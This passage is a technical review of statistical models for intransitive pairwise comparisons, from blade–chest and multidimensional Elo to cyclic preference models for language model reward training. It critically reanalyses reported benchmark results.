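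Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that one block gives either a ranking or a cycle that includes every option. It gives a cycle if the origin is inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, and a ranking if the origin is outside. Bradley–Terry puts all the points on a line that misses the origin, so it always gives a ranking.

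When there is a ranking, we can rotate the points until every y is positive and rewrite the formula as

log-odds of a over b = y(a) × y(b) × (x(a)/y(a) − x(b)/y(b))

Bertrand and colleagues call x/y an option's strength and y its consistency. The stronger option is always the favourite, and an option with higher consistency beats weaker options, and loses to stronger ones, more reliably. Giving a, b and c strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0 and consistencies of 0.81, 3.40 and 0.50 fits the earlier matrix with P(a,b) = 0.8, P(b,c) = 0.7 and P(a,c) = 0.6, which no single-score model can reproduce.

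### The blade–chest model

Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced the best-known vector model, blade–chest, in 2016. Each option has two d-dimensional vectors, an attack vector called its blade and a defence vector called its chest, and usually a score s as well. The model has two forms.

Inner-product form: log-odds = blade(a)·chest(b) − blade(b)·chest(a) + s(a) − s(b)

Distance form: log-odds = |blade(b) − chest(a)|² − |blade(a) − chest(b)|² + s(a) − s(b)

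In the distance form, a has an advantage if its blade is closer to b's chest than b's blade is to a's chest. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) shows how to represent rock-paper-scissors this way in two dimensions. Rock's blade is at scissors' chest, scissors' blade is at paper's chest and paper's blade is at rock's chest. If the three chests are the corners of a triangle with sides of length L, the favourite in each pair wins with log-odds of L².

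The distance and inner-product forms can represent exactly the same tables. If we multiply out the squares, the distance form becomes twice the inner-product form plus a difference between two scores, where each option's extra score is |chest|² − |blade|². The model already has a free score for each option, which can absorb this extra score. *An Intransitivity Model for Matchup and Pairwise Comparison* (Gu, Duan and Kashima) reports that the inner-product form always predicts better, which must be a result of how the forms are trained.

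Chen and Joachims proved that, with enough dimensions, the model can represent any comparison matrix. It can approach probabilities of 0 and 1 but not reach them. For the inner-product form, n dimensions are enough. Let a's blade vector be 1 in position a and 0 elsewhere, and let position a of b's chest vector be half the log-odds that a beats b. Then blade(a)·chest(b) is half the required log-odds, and subtracting blade(b)·chest(a) adds the other half.

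Half as many dimensions are enough, because we can put the x coordinates of all the blocks in the blades and the y coordinates in the chests. Without scores, the number of dimensions needed is therefore exactly half the rank of the table. For the 35 characters of *Super Street Fighter IV*, that is at most 17. But 17 dimensions means 1,190 coordinates to describe 595 pairs, which doesn't simplify the table. The model can only help to predict unseen matchups if a few dimensions approximate the table well, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

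### Training and results

Training adjusts the vectors and scores to make the observed results as probable as possible, with a penalty to discourage overfitting. It starts from random vectors and improves them in small steps. Chen's released software trains on 50% of the results, uses 20% to choose settings such as the number of dimensions, and keeps 30% for the final test. By default, it penalizes the distance between each option's blade and chest. If the two are equal for every option, the vector terms cancel and only the scores remain, so this penalty pulls the model towards Bradley–Terry unless the data support something more complicated.

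Gu and colleagues compared the inner-product form with Bradley–Terry on eleven data sets, using the same 50–20–30 split. They also tested their own neural-network version. Here is how often each model picked the winner in seven of the data sets, in percent:

| | Bradley–Terry | blade–chest | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of sushi | 65.3 | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| 100 kinds of sushi | 62.6 | 62.4 | 65.6 |
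| films | 67.9 | 67.9 | 69.7 |
| an election with 13 candidates | 51.9 | 53.1 | 56.0 |
| *Street Fighter* | 50.8 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| *Dota* | 63.3 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| *Pokémon* | 81.6 | 85.0 | 89.5 |

The original blade–chest model gained little over Bradley–Terry except on *Pokémon*, a game whose designers gave each type of creature strengths and weaknesses against other types. It gained less than a percentage point on the four elections not shown. Its one-point gain on *Street Fighter* was smaller than the standard deviation across random splits of the data, which was 1.7 points.

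The neural version did better, but perhaps not because it can represent cycles. It gained a percentage point on the ten kinds of sushi, where Gu and colleagues found no cycles. A more flexible model can improve on Bradley–Terry there because a model with one score per item can predict the wrong favourite even when a ranking exists, or because the network trains better. An earlier neural version of blade–chest by Chen and Joachims came within a quarter of a percentage point of the new one on every data set. The figures also measure only how often each model predicts the winner, so they would not show better probability estimates that left the favourites unchanged.

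### Related models

Several other models use coordinates in a similar way. In 2005, David Causeur and François Husson extended Bradley–Terry to two dimensions, giving each option two numbers instead of one. Gu and colleagues note that this model was tried only on very small data sets.

Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo, or mElo, adds blocks to the Elo rating:

log-odds of a over b = r(a) − r(b) + sum over k blocks of (x(a)y(b) − x(b)y(a))

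r is an ordinary rating, and without blocks the model is Elo. The ratings represent the score part of the Hodge decomposition, and the blocks approximate the cyclic part. After each game, the winner's point moves towards the position a quarter turn clockwise from the loser's, where the winner's advantage would be greatest, and the loser's point moves towards the position a quarter turn anticlockwise from the winner's. Both points move further when the result is more surprising.

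They tried it on eight programs that play the board game Go, seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. Three of them formed a cycle:

| | observed | Elo | mElo with one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) beats AlphaGo (policy network) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| AlphaGo (policy network) beats Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen beats AlphaGo (value network) | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

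Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs. However, eight programs form only 28 pairs, and mElo has up to 18 free parameters to fit them, compared with 7 for Elo. mElo was therefore bound to fit the observed table more closely. The result shows that mElo can represent a cycle, but not that it would predict new games better.

Bertrand and colleagues leave out the separate ratings and fit blocks to the whole table. This uses fewer numbers, but the blocks then have to represent the ranking too. They tested their method on artificial games by hiding 20% of the entries and predicting them. On a pure cycle, a single score had an average squared error of 0.079, and one block had almost none. On an equal mixture of a Bradley–Terry table and a cycle, one block was hardly better than a single score (0.034 against 0.036). Two blocks reduced the error to about 0.0025, as expected, because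 the ranking and the cycle need one block each.

They also found that their method predicted better than mElo on a range of real and artificial games. This comparison is hard to interpret, because mElo had a larger error even on a pure Bradley–Terry game, which it can represent exactly. Some of mElo's disadvantage must therefore come from how they fitted the model.

*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024), which first appeared in 2017, gives each option one vector v instead of a blade and a chest. Two matrices, shared by all the options, turn these vectors into log-odds:

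log-odds of a over b = v(a)·Σv(b) + v(a)·Γv(a) − v(b)·Γv(b)

The first term depends on the matchup, and the other two act as scores, so the same coordinates determine both an option's general strength and its strength against particular opponents. The blade–chest vectors are the special case in which Σ pairs each blade coordinate with a chest coordinate.

Gu and colleagues instead replace the vectors with a table Y that has one entry for each ordered pair:

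log-odds of a over b = s(a) − s(b) + Y(a,b) − Y(b,a)

The model limits the rank of Y to at most D. With D = 0, it is Bradley–Terry. With D = 1, it adds one block and can already represent cycles. With no limit on the rank, it can represent any table. It is mathematically the same model as blade–chest with D dimensions, because a table has rank at most D exactly when its entries are products of D-dimensional vectors.

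In practice, Y is computed by a neural network from descriptions of both options rather than being fitted directly. The simplest version in the paper cannot represent cycles, because it makes Y(a,b) a weighted sum of the coordinates of a and b, and subtracting Y(b,a) leaves only a difference between two scores. The network needs a nonlinear layer to represent anything beyond Bradley–Terry.

### Different coordinates, same predictions

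The data don't fully determine the coordinates, which limits how we can interpret them. In one block, the log-odds of a over b are twice the area of the triangle formed by a, b and the origin, with a sign that depends on the direction from a to b around the origin. Rotating all the points leaves every area unchanged, and so does doubling every x while halving every y. Because of these transformations, the 200 coordinates for 100 options amount to only 197 meaningful numbers, about twice as many as in a single-score model.

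The Schur form rules out stretching, because it makes the vectors of x and y coordinates equal in length and at right angles. Strang and colleagues note that each block can still be rotated freely. Blocks of equal strength can also be mixed with each other. In their analysis of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide troops between battlefields, the battlefields were interchangeable. The blocks therefore came in sets of three with the same strength, and the individual blocks had no unique meaning. With noisy data, blocks of nearly equal strength will be unstable too.

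*Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) proves that any finite coordinate system of this general kind is a linear transformation of the blocks, so other coordinates have the same problem.

Adding scores creates another ambiguity. In the rock-paper-scissors example, all three options can have a score of zero. But if we add 1 to every x and give each option a score equal to its y, the changes cancel in every pair. The probabilities stay the same, yet scissors now has the highest score and paper the lowest. So a score in the blade–chest model doesn't measure overall strength. mElo avoids this ambiguity by requiring each coordinate to add up to zero over all the options. Even then, as with HodgeRank's scores, a higher-rated option can lose to a lower-rated one. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) also points out that mElo doesn't provide a way of rating options on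 its own.

The consistency numbers have a similar problem. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds, with scores of 1, 0 and −1. If y = 1 for everyone, all three players are equally consistent. Rescaling the coordinates and rotating them by 30 degrees changes the consistencies to 1.34, 0.78 and 0.23 without changing any probability. The strengths stay in the same order, so it is safer to interpret that order than the numbers themselves.

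### What one can read from the coordinates

The relative positions of points within a block can still be informative. Strang and colleagues analysed battles between 735 kinds of Pokémon. In the strongest block, the points lay on a curve that didn't go around the origin, with faster Pokémon further along it, so this block was mainly a ranking by speed. In the second block, the points formed clusters by type. The water, fire and grass clusters formed a triangle around the origin, which matches the cycle in the game's rules, in which water beats fire, fire beats grass and grass beats water. The method found this from the results of battles, without data on the types.

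Using one block to decide whether the whole game is transitive is riskier. Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one block can be a ranking. If two were, we could rotate both until all their y coordinates were positive. But the Schur form requires these two lists of coordinates to be at right angles, which is impossible if every number in both is positive. They call a game transitive if its strongest block is a ranking, and on this basis they found chess more transitive than *StarCraft II*.

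This rule can fail for a game with a perfectly clear ranking. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats d, each with log-odds of 1. The other three pairs are almost even, with the higher-ranked option barely ahead. The table then splits into two blocks roughly as follows:

| | log-odds | stronger block | weaker block |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| b over c | 1.00 | 1.17 | −0.17 |
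| c over d | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| a over c | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b over d | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| a over d | 0.00 | −0.45 | 0.45 |

The stronger block accounts for 87% of the squared log-odds, but it is a cycle in which d beats a 61% of the time. A model with only this block would therefore predict a cycle, although the real table has none. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) contrasts this approach with mElo, which removes the scores before looking for blocks. This gives the ranking its own component, but as with HodgeRank, what remains can be cyclic even when the game is not.

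The number of blocks to keep is also a matter of judgment. Makhijani and Ugander wrote in 2018 that very little was known about the right dimension for blade–chest models. In Strang and colleagues' experiments, four blocks captured at least 89% of the squared advantages in a simplified form of poker, whether the deck had 3 cards or 13. In Colonel Blotto with 75 troops and three battlefields, three blocks captured about 80%, but reaching 95% took twelve. Both tables were calculated exactly. When a table is estimated from a limited number of real contests, some of the weaker blocks will be noise, and including them can make predictions worse.

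## Fitting cyclic models to sparse data and measuring what they gain

Each extra number a model has to estimate adds some noise to its predictions, so a cyclic model predicts better than a model with one score per player only if capturing cycles helps more than the added noise hurts. One way to compare them is by log loss, the average of −log(p) over new games, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and a model that gives each player a 50% chance in every game has a log loss of 0.693.

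Fitting m free parameters to T games adds about m/(2T) to the log loss, by a standard large-sample approximation. If each player has g games, one score per player adds about 1/g, and one block, which has two coordinates per player, adds about 2/g. A block adds about 0.05 with 40 games per player and 0.0005 with 4,000. A penalty on large coordinates reduces this increase, but also makes the model miss part of any real cycle.

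### How many observed cycles are noise

Loops that come only from noise are common when each pair has few results, and they disappear as results accumulate. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds, a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, so a beats c 69% of the time. If we compare each pair several times and record who won more often, the three winners form a loop this often:

| comparisons per pair | loops |
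|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 25 | 4% |
| 200 | almost never |

*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* counts loops of three in seven public data sets. Dividing each data set's records by its number of pairs shows how sparse it is:

| | options | records per pair | reported share of loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | 10 | 2,222 | 0% |
| election | 16 | 369 | 0.4% |
| jokes | 100 | 180 | 1.8% |
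| *Street Fighter* | 35 | 8 | 23.9% |
| sushi | 100 | 5 | 26.9% |
| films | 1,682 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| *Dota* | 757 | 0.04 | 97.6% |

Loops are rare where pairs have more than a hundred records and common where they have five to eight, which is the pattern noise would produce. We cannot conclude anything from the last two data sets, because most pairs have no records.

The larger percentages also can't be shares of all directed loops, as the paper describes them. Every three options have two possible directed loops, but if each pair has one winner, at most about 14% of all directed loops can occur in data sets of these sizes. Even as a share of triplets, the 26.9% for sushi is slightly above the maximum for 100 options. Ties might explain that excess, but the *Dota* figure must have a different denominator.

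The paper's predictions suggest that few of the loops are real. Training keeps the matchup matrix in its vector model skew-symmetric, as required, by adjusting an unrestricted matrix and subtracting its transpose. On the 100 kinds of sushi, the model picked the winner 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for Bradley–Terry. On *Street Fighter* the figures were 53.6% and 53.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between test sets. Cycles among options that rarely meet or are nearly even can have little effect on accuracy, but if a quarter of all triplets were strong cycles, Bradley–Terry should have done clearly worse.

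### Limiting the total strength of the blocks

Training a blade–chest model can stop at a poor solution, because its likelihood isn't concave in the vectors. Lee and Chen avoid this by estimating the whole table M of log-odds at once. They choose the skew-symmetric M that maximises the log-likelihood

sum over pairs of (wins of a over b × log P(a,b) + wins of b over a × log P(b,a))

where P(a,b) is the probability that M implies, subject to

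nuclear norm of M ≤ C × n

The nuclear norm is the sum of a table's singular values. In a skew-symmetric table, each block's strength counts twice in that sum, so the nuclear norm is twice the blocks' total strength. The limit permits a few strong blocks or many weak ones, which is why Lee and Chen call the table approximately low-rank. For a table with one block and typical log-odds of about 1, C is about 1.4.

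Limiting the nuclear norm is easier than limiting the number of blocks because the tables within a given nuclear norm form a convex set. The log-likelihood is concave in M, so any table in this set that small changes within the set can't improve has the highest likelihood in the set. The tables with at most one block don't form a convex set, since the average of two one-block tables can have two blocks.

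The algorithm starts with every pair even and repeats these steps:

- Change the log-odds of each pair in proportion to its actual wins minus its expected wins.
- If the nuclear norm is above the limit, subtract the same amount from the strength of every block, removing any block that would fall below zero.
- Search between the old table and the new one for the point with the highest likelihood.

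For example, suppose three blocks have strengths of 5, 2 and 1, and their total is limited to 4. Subtracting 1.5 from each reduces the first two to 3.5 and 0.5 and removes the third.

### How the error depends on sparsity

Suppose each pair has a chance of about p of being compared, so that each option meets about pn others. Lee and Chen prove that, with high probability, the average squared error of the estimated win probabilities is at most

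constant × C / √(pn)

They also prove a lower bound of the same order for every possible method. Meeting four times as many opponents therefore halves the error. Under strong stochastic transitivity (SST), it would cut the minimax error to about a quarter, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate is slower here because the model allows many weak blocks. A table with exactly k blocks has only about 2kn free parameters, so its error should be closer to k/(pn).

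The theorem requires p to be at least of order log(n)/n, since below that level some options probably have no chain of comparisons connecting them to the rest. It also assumes that all pairs are about equally likely to be compared. Lee and Chen can drop this assumption, but the rate then changes. Estimating every entry accurately, rather than only on average, takes much more data. Their guarantee for this case requires a fixed number of blocks and a p of at least order log(n)/n^(1/3), which is about 0.6 for 2,000 players, ignoring constants. In their *StarCraft II* data, p is about 0.02.

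In simulations with 500 to 2,000 options and one to ten blocks, their method always had a smaller error than Bradley–Terry. This was an easy test, because random blocks contain almost no overall ranking and the method was given the correct value of C. In the hardest setting, the method took nearly five hours per fit on average, compared with about a second for Bradley–Terry.

### StarCraft and tennis

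Lee and Chen then tried the method on professional matches. They used half of the matches for training, 20% to choose C and 30% for the final test. This is how often each model picked the winner:

| | players | pairs that had met | Bradley–Terry | Lee and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StarCraft II*, 2010–2016 | 1,958 | 1.9% | 71.3% | 76.6% |
| men's tennis, 2000–2018 | 723 | 6.4% | 65.8% | 65.2% |

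The cyclic model's log loss was 11% lower than Bradley–Terry's for *StarCraft II* and 3% higher for tennis. Lee and Chen suggest that the cyclic model did better on *StarCraft II* because players can choose among many kinds of units and strategies. For tennis, they give much the same explanation as Makhijani and Ugander, that professionals can't succeed with a weakness.

The tennis result may also arise because the limit on the nuclear norm shrinks the score differences along with the cycles, which pulls the model towards even matches instead of towards Bradley–Terry. The value chosen for tennis, C = 0.43, keeps the typical log-odds over all pairs below about 0.3, at which the favourite wins about 57% of the time. A version that limited only the cyclic part could reduce to Bradley–Terry when the data contain no cycles, and might do no worse than Bradley–Terry on tennis.

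The earlier finding that more than 70% of *StarCraft* triplets violate transitivity is less informative than the gain in accuracy. A table of independent random log-odds would violate SST in 75% of triplets, because a quarter of triplets would form cycles, and in two-thirds of the rest the most lopsided pair would not be the strongest and weakest players. Nearly all of the *StarCraft* triplets also include at least one pair of players who never met, so the model had to fill in at least one of the three probabilities.

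The gain in accuracy may not come from cycles either. The Bradley–Terry model in this test gives each player one fixed score for the whole period, so changes in strength over time can look like matchup effects, as in the basketball data.

### A few matchup effects in baseball

A league with few teams and many games allows a different approach. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* adds a matchup term to the scores:

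log-odds of a over b = s(a) − s(b) + θ(a,b)

Pairs share a few values of θ because a separate value for each pair would fit the noise. With K levels, each θ is zero, one of K positive numbers, or the negative of one of them. With K = 0, every θ is zero, so the log-odds depend only on the teams' skill scores. Teams also share a limited number of these scores. To make the parameters unique, the model chooses one team and sets θ to zero for every pair that includes it.

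The number of levels is unknown, so the paper estimates it with reversible-jump Markov chain Monte Carlo, a Bayesian method. The algorithm explores possible models by changing values, moving teams or pairs between levels, splitting or merging levels, and adding or deleting empty ones. It spends more time on models that fit the data and the prior well, and the predictions average over all the models it visits.

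The data cover nine American League seasons, with 14 or 15 teams in each. Teams in the same division played each other about 20 times a season, and other pairs five to seven times. For 2018, the results favoured a single positive level of θ. The prior probability that K = 0 was 14%, and the estimated posterior probability was zero. One of the larger effects was Baltimore's advantage over Tampa Bay, a higher-ranked team that it beat in 11 of 19 games. That record is weak evidence on its own, because a team with a 30% chance in each game wins at least 11 of 19 about 1% of the time, and 15 teams form 105 pairs.

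The test on held-out games is more convincing. The paper fitted each model to a random 70% of a season's games and predicted the rest, repeating this 100 times. Averaged over the nine seasons, the models improved on a coin toss by these amounts:

| | reduction in log loss |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.017 |
| blade–chest | 0.021 |
| majority vote over several skills | 0.022 |
| shared matchup levels | 0.047 |

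A model would achieve 0.017 by correctly giving every favourite a 59% chance, and 0.047 by correctly giving every favourite a 65% chance. The new model did best in all nine seasons. Grouping teams by skill can explain part of this, but not all, because estimating a separate score for each team adds only about 0.01 to the log loss.

However, the random split may favour matchup terms. Baseball teams usually play each other several times on consecutive days at the same ground, so games from one visit can appear in both the training and test data. A matchup term can then pick up injuries, recent form or home advantage, which none of the models include. Predicting later games from earlier ones would show whether the effects last.

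The model also gets no information about θ for teams that never meet, so it can't replace a vector model for thousands of players. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* criticises it for measuring matchup effects as departures from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, because cycles can distort the Bradley–Terry scores. The paper proposes a model that separates scores from cycles, as HodgeRank does, and uses a prior that shrinks most cyclic terms almost to zero but lets a few stay large. This model also gives the probability that the true matrix satisfies each form of stochastic transitivity, which is often more useful than a count of loops.

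### Predicting the next game

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, predicted each game using only the games before it. They first tested Bradley–Terry on eight data sets by checking whether extra terms estimated from half of the games improved its fit to the other half. They rejected it on all eight. They then compared three systems with one rating per player (Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill) with a model that fits four blocks to the whole table. The table shows the log loss, taking the best of the three single-rating systems:

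| | games per player | single rating | four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StarCraft* | 39 | 0.569 | 0.583 |
| Renju, a board game | 50 | 0.600 | 0.611 |
| tennis | 53 | 0.621 | 0.637 |
| Go | 60 | 0.632 | 0.637 |
| chess | 125 | 0.631 | 0.639 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 |
| *Hearthstone*, a card game | 4,626 | 0.689 | 0.685 |
| votes between chatbots | 23,157 | 0.660 | 0.661 |

The single rating did better in all six games with up to about 200 games per player, even though Bradley–Terry is wrong for all of them. One of the six is *StarCraft*, with results from the same kind of professional matches that Lee and Chen studied. The two findings are compatible if much of Lee and Chen's gain came from changes in players' strength, which Elo tracks by updating ratings after every game. Differences in fitting may also matter, since the four-block model learns in small steps and may not find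 the best solution.

In *Hearthstone*, where the "players" are 27 types of card deck, using four blocks more than doubled the small improvement over a coin toss. The amount of data seems to matter more than the game. When Tang and colleagues kept only Go players with at least 5,000 games, leaving 480 players who averaged about 2,000 games each against one another, the four-block model beat Elo. In simulated games with identical win probabilities, how the models compared also depended mainly on the number of games per player.

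A cyclic model is therefore most likely to help when there are few options with thousands of comparisons each, as with decks or game characters. With fewer than a few hundred games per player, a regularly updated single rating is safer unless a cyclic model has already predicted later games better. The baseball results suggest an exception for small leagues where many pairs share the same matchup effect, but this still needs to be tested on later games. Even with plenty of data, a cyclic model gains little if the cycles are weak. The chatbot votes had by far the most comparisons per option, yet the best four-block model, even when fitted to all the votes, was hardly better than the best single scores.

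## Preference models for language model responses

A vector model for chess learns each player's coordinates from that player's games. Nearly every language model response is new and has no past comparisons to learn from, so a neural network, usually an adapted language model, computes the numbers from the text instead. A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. The difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that the first is better, as in Bradley–Terry. A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that the first is better. It doesn't have to use scores, so it can represent cycles among responses to the same prompt.

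### Both responses in one input

The simplest preference model is a language model trained to read the prompt and both responses as one text and predict which response won. This joint-input model can represent cycles, but its prediction depends on which response comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that language models don't treat earlier and later text symmetrically. Shuffling the order of the responses during training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

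For example, suppose responses *a*, *b* and *c* deserve scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, but the model adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. If *a* comes first, the model gives it a 77% chance of beating *b*. If *b* comes first, the model gives it a 69% chance of beating *a*. These two probabilities should add up to 100%, but add up to 146%. The bias can also create a cycle. If *a* is shown before *b*, *b* before *c* and *c* before *a*, the model favours *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*.

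Averaging the results from both orders removes this cycle, because each response in a pair gets the bonus once, but it doubles the number of model runs. Comparing every pair of K responses in both orders takes K(K−1) runs. For 100 responses, that is 9,900 runs, compared with 100 for a reward model.

### One vector per response

Zhang and colleagues' general preference model (GPM) avoids both problems. It runs the language model once per response and turns the result into a vector with an even number of coordinates. Each pair of coordinates x and y forms a block, as in the vector models described earlier:

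s(a,b) = sum over blocks of λ × (x(a)y(b) − x(b)y(a))

log-odds of a over b = s(a,b) / β

Swapping a and b reverses the sign of the score, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The network computes each block's non-negative weight λ from the prompt alone, so it could give more weight to one block for a poem request and to another for a factual question. With only one block, the weight affects the prediction's confidence but not which response is favoured.

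The constant β is 0.1 in the experiments, and the model scales every vector to length 1, so |s| is at most the largest λ. Three vectors spaced equally around a circle form a cycle. With λ = 1, each response beats the next 99.98% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 8.7.

For each training pair with winner w and loser l, the loss is

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−s(w,l)/β)))

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with s/β in place of the score difference. If the data include the share of raters who preferred each response, the loss averages over the two possible outcomes, weighted by those shares.

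Comparing every pair among K responses takes K runs of the language model and about K² products between short vectors. The products take very little compute compared with the runs.

Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2n coordinates can represent any table of log-odds for n responses, using essentially the same construction as for blade–chest. They also show that n coordinates are enough when n is even, so eight coordinates can reproduce any table for up to eight responses.

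The theorem does not show that a network can compute suitable vectors from the text of a new response. It also allows vectors of any length. With one block and vectors of length 1, each response is described only by its angle, and the model can't reproduce Bradley–Terry exactly. For example, if a beats b and b beats c with log-odds of 1 each, the log-odds of a over c must be slightly below the 2 that Bradley–Terry gives. A second block solves this, because the vectors can differ in length within the first block and still have a total length of 1.

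### Constructed cycles

To test whether the model can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several responses each. A language model had rated the responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues built four data sets of 216 to 363 cases each by selecting responses that form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair. For example, response a might be more honest than b, b more truthful than c, and c more helpful than a.

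GPM predicted the winner 100% of the time in all four data sets, while a Bradley–Terry reward model was right between 50% and 62.9% of the time. The paper's abstract likens this to random guessing, but no reward model can exceed 67% on these data, because any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right.

The experiment shows that GPM can fit cycles that a reward model can't, but not that people's preferences form cycles. These cycles come from changing the question between comparisons without indicating the change in the model's input. The test is also easy, because Zhang and colleagues trained for 50 passes over a few hundred cases, then tested on the same data sets with different pairs.

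### Benchmark gains that don't involve cycles

RewardBench tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses to a prompt, in conversation, safety and reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models and GPMs on about 80,000 preference pairs, starting from language models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. With the smaller model, the average RewardBench score rose from 74.85% for Bradley–Terry to 82.29% for the best GPM, which had six coordinates. With the larger one, it rose from 90.56% to 91.90%, and the best GPM had eight coordinates.

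The ability to represent cycles can't directly explain these gains. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and each RewardBench question has only two, so a reward model could in principle answer every question correctly. Cycles in the training data might indirectly reduce a reward model's accuracy by distorting its scores, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test for this.

Extra coordinates don't explain most of the gain either. The version with two coordinates scored 80.33% on the smaller model, although it has only one free number per response, as a reward model does. More coordinates didn't consistently help, since eight scored lower than six.

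Differences in training seem to be the main reason. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, trained both kinds of model again with identical settings. These are the average RewardBench scores, in percent:

| | Bradley–Terry | GPM, 2 coordinates | GPM, 4 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 |
| 2 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 80.79 |
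| 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.60 |
| 8 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.08 |

On the smaller model, retraining reduced GPM's advantage from more than 5 points to about 1, almost entirely because Bradley–Terry improved. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues also divided the reward model's score differences by 0.1, which the loss in the original paper doesn't do. This scaling changes how quickly a reward model learns, but not what it can represent.

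Zhang and colleagues also used each model's preferences to train a chatbot, then evaluated the chatbot on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judge compares its answers with those of a reference model. In all 12 combinations of model size, training method and training round, the chatbot trained with GPM won more often than the one trained with Bradley–Terry. But it wrote longer answers, up to 65% longer, and such judges tend to pick longer answers. After the benchmark's correction for length, the GPM chatbot did worse than the Bradley–Terry one in 10 of the 12 combinations.

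Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may capture the value of answers that cover several aspects of a request. That is possible, but a judge can prefer longer answers without having cyclic preferences. Of these results, only those on the constructed data can be traced to cyclic preferences.

### Adding a score back

Huang and colleagues criticise GPM for using the same vectors to represent both the overall ranking and the cycles. Suppose three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. GPM can't represent this with one block, because one block gives either a ranking or a cycle that includes every option. It can with two blocks, if one represents the cycle and the other represents the fourth response's advantage.

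They also claim that, for any fixed number of blocks, the model cannot represent some cycles together with a best response. Their proof uses a cycle in which every block contains the same circle of vectors. But a single block can produce the same log-odds, which leaves the other blocks free to represent a best response, so the example doesn't prove the claim.

The problem does arise with two blocks in a different example. Suppose five responses form a loop in which each beats the next with log-odds of 1, and all other pairs are even. Reproducing these log-odds exactly takes at least two blocks, and with only two, the five response vectors must add up to zero. The log-odds of any sixth response against the five then add up to zero as well, so it can't beat them all. A third block would solve the problem.

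Huang and colleagues' hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) adds an explicit score r:

log-odds of a over b = r(a) − r(b) + the contribution of the blocks

This model has the same form as multidimensional Elo, except that a network computes the numbers from the text. A GPM with one more block and no limit on vector length could represent everything this model can, so the separate score may help only by making the ranking easier to learn.

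A test of HRC and GPM used constructed data with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Both kinds of model first learned to recognise the best response, which raised accuracy from 50% to 75%. HRC and GPM with four coordinates then learned the cycle, but GPM with two coordinates did not. HRC learned to recognise the best response faster than GPM with four coordinates and had a higher final accuracy.

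They also used RewardBench 2, in which a model usually has to pick the one good response out of four. Here are the average scores in percent, taking the better of two versions of GPM and HRC:

| | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2 billion parameters | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, 8 billion parameters | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, 2 billion parameters | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
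| RewardBench 2, 8 billion parameters | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

HRC came first in every row, but its lead over the next-best model was only about 1 point. Removing individual components of HRC changed its average on RewardBench 2 by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, so a lead of this size could partly be luck. Huang and colleagues emphasize the questions with several equally good answers. All the reported scores on those questions are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that there are 102 of them and that HRC's lead of 0.98 points comes from a single question. A model also doesn't need cyclic preferences to answer these questions well, since a reward model can give all the good answers a high score.

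HRC doesn't fully separate the ranking from the cycles. The blocks are purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model with two coordinates plus a score, the average vector was (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53 out of a maximum of 1. The blocks were therefore probably also representing part of the ranking, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

The chatbot results also suggest that the score matters more than the cyclic part. After three rounds of training with the same method, these were the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent:

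| size of preference model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC | HRC with changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 40.1 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 44.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | 40.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 | 41.9 |

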